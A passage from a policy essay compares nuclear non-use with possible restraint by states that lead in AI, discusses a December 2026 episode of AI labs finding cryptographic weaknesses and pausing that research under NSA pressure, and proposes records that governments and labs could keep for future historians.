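Suppose that a state secretly exploited its AI advantage three times, and that each operation had a 20 per cent chance of coming to light within a generation. The chance that none came to light would be 0.8³, or 51 per cent. Someone who initially thought three secret uses and none equally likely, and then saw a clean record for a generation, should put the chance that the state had held back at only 66 per cent. The estimates of nuclear risk from years without an attack depended on knowing that there had been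 no attacks, but outsiders could not be sure that a state had never exploited its AI advantage.

The operations that came to light would also be a biased sample, over-representing clumsy ones and those of governments with a free press or disgruntled insiders. A government that had held back would find it hard to prove. Its rivals would need to know that its known AI systems could not do the damage or would refuse to, and that it had no secret ones. Checking for secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country.

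### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately led them to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand quantum computers.

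The companies may have kept their methods secret, as their statement suggests, to protect people until they could switch to the newer standards. They may also have been following the government's wishes or guarding their own reputations. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes officials and companies trying to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Someone in government may also have wanted to keep the weaknesses secret to exploit them.

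Anthropic's earlier conduct helps only a little in choosing between these motives. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two other attacks in some detail and explained that they did not affect any system in use. We should expect a company that wants to protect the public to publish harmless findings and withhold dangerous ones. But a spy agency would also want the dangerous ones kept secret, and would not object to publishing weaknesses in systems that nobody uses.

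The NSA's behaviour is more informative. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the agency urged operators of the most sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. An agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had no reason to draw attention to them. Still, the NSA could protect American networks while reading foreign ones, because much of the world will take years to switch. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems, for instance, is the end of 2030.

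Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, did not expect that criminals could exploit the discovery. He called it "the domain of national security" and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His remark leaves open the possibility that states could exploit it. There is no public evidence that any government has done so, but we would probably see none even if one had.

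Events over the next two days made the companies' motives even harder to judge. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the NSA's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the agency had told the laboratories to stop using AI in encryption research. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused this research, and new rules might require researchers to hold security clearances and show the NSA their findings first. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter for the news of possible restrictions.

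A historian who knew only that three companies stopped this research in December 2026 might take it for voluntary restraint. The pause would look the same from outside if the companies had stopped because the NSA told them to. It would also look the same if the agency had then used its early access to break into foreign networks, which would make the pause part of an attack.

### What the nuclear record can still support

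The nuclear record refutes the claim that a state will always use a weapon its enemies lack. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons until 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. This is probably the closest parallel to a state that leads in AI and fears losing its lead. The United States also did not use nuclear weapons in the Korean or Vietnam wars. Anyone who predicts that a state leading in AI is bound to dominate all others has to explain why nuclear history went differently.

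But the American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive advantage. The stockpile was small in 1949, probably too small to guarantee the defeat of the Soviet Union, whose army was within reach of Western Europe. By the Vietnam War the arsenal was enormous, but the United States could tolerate losing. No president since 1945 has had an overwhelming advantage, a vital reason to use it and no retaliation to fear, all at the same time.

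Truman came closest to that position in August 1945, before any norm against using nuclear weapons existed, and he used two. The comparison is imperfect because he was fighting a total war, while a state leading in AI might well be at peace. But a state that gains a new kind of power before anyone has formed habits about using it is in a situation closer to that of 1945 than to that of 1991, after 45 years in which no state had used nuclear weapons.

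We can't estimate a reliable probability from the record either, because three serious occasions without nuclear use would be compatible with a risk of use as high as 63 per cent on each. The record also gives no reason to expect more restraint from a democracy, since autocracies have held back too.

The weight a forecast deserves therefore depends on what it predicts. The record gives good reason to expect that a state ahead in AI would avoid threatening the survival of a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival's weapons will probably still work as a deterrent. It gives some reason to expect caution about openly killing large numbers of people in a weaker country, at least while the leading state needs allies. It gives almost no reason to expect restraint in threats, sabotage or secret interference, since nuclear-armed states made threats freely and nuclear weapons were useless for sabotage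 and secret interference.

### Records to keep now

Scholars of nuclear non-use lack records that would have been easy to keep, such as a note of Truman's reasons for sparing the Yalu dam. Governments and AI laboratories can still avoid leaving the same gaps. The table lists records that would help later historians determine whether there was restraint and, if so, explain it.

| Record | Who should keep it | What it could show |
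|---|---|---|
| Dated tests of what each AI system could do, including unreleased systems | Laboratories and government testers | Whether the state had an advantage it could have used |
| Logs of who used the most capable systems, for what, and who removed any limits on them | Laboratories, armed forces and intelligence agencies | Whether a secret attack took place |
| Full lists of options in a crisis, with the reasons for rejecting each | Defence and intelligence staffs | Whether officials thought an AI attack useless, dangerous or wrong, or never considered it |
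| Estimates of how rivals could retaliate and when they would catch up | Intelligence agencies | How much deterrence and precedent mattered |
| Polls, legal advice and allied warnings, with a note of who read them and when | Leaders' offices | How much opinion mattered |
| Government requests to laboratories, and the answers | Both sides | Whether a laboratory chose to hold back or obeyed an order |
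| Dates of each dangerous discovery, each report of it and each decision to withhold it | Laboratories and government | Which motive came first |
| Advice from AI systems, with the exact question and version | Whoever asked | Whether a leader followed the advice, and whether it changed when someone asked again |

The usage logs matter most, because without them historians could not establish whether the state held back at all. A government with something to hide would also want to destroy these logs more than any other records, so a copy should go to a custodian outside the agency concerned, such as a court or a legislative committee. Patell and Guest make related proposals to reassure rivals, which include auditing any removal of limits from government AI systems and ending the practice of telling only a handful of members of Congress about the most secret weapons programmes. Those changes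 would also leave more records, held by more people.

Records of when AI companies decided to withhold something are easy to keep and could be very valuable. Powell's objection to nuclear planning in the Gulf is informative mainly because he says he raised it before he saw the study. Similarly, if Anthropic or OpenAI decided to withhold its methods before it spoke to the government, the decision was probably its own. The companies have good security reasons for not publishing their exact timelines now, but they could preserve them under seal.

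AI laboratories' records are at particular risk of being lost, because the law that makes the State Department publish its foreign policy records does not cover private companies. A company can delete its messages on a schedule, go bankrupt or lose the employees who remember what happened. Governments could require laboratories to preserve documents about dangerous capabilities and deposit them with a national archive after a fixed period.

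Officials should also record their reasons and the technical details in separate documents, so that secrecy about the details does not delay the release of the reasons. A memo can explain why a president refused to exploit a weakness in encryption without describing the weakness.

People who know that historians will read their memos may write them to make themselves look good. Archives should therefore keep working drafts, rejected options and ordinary messages as well as the formal statement of reasons.
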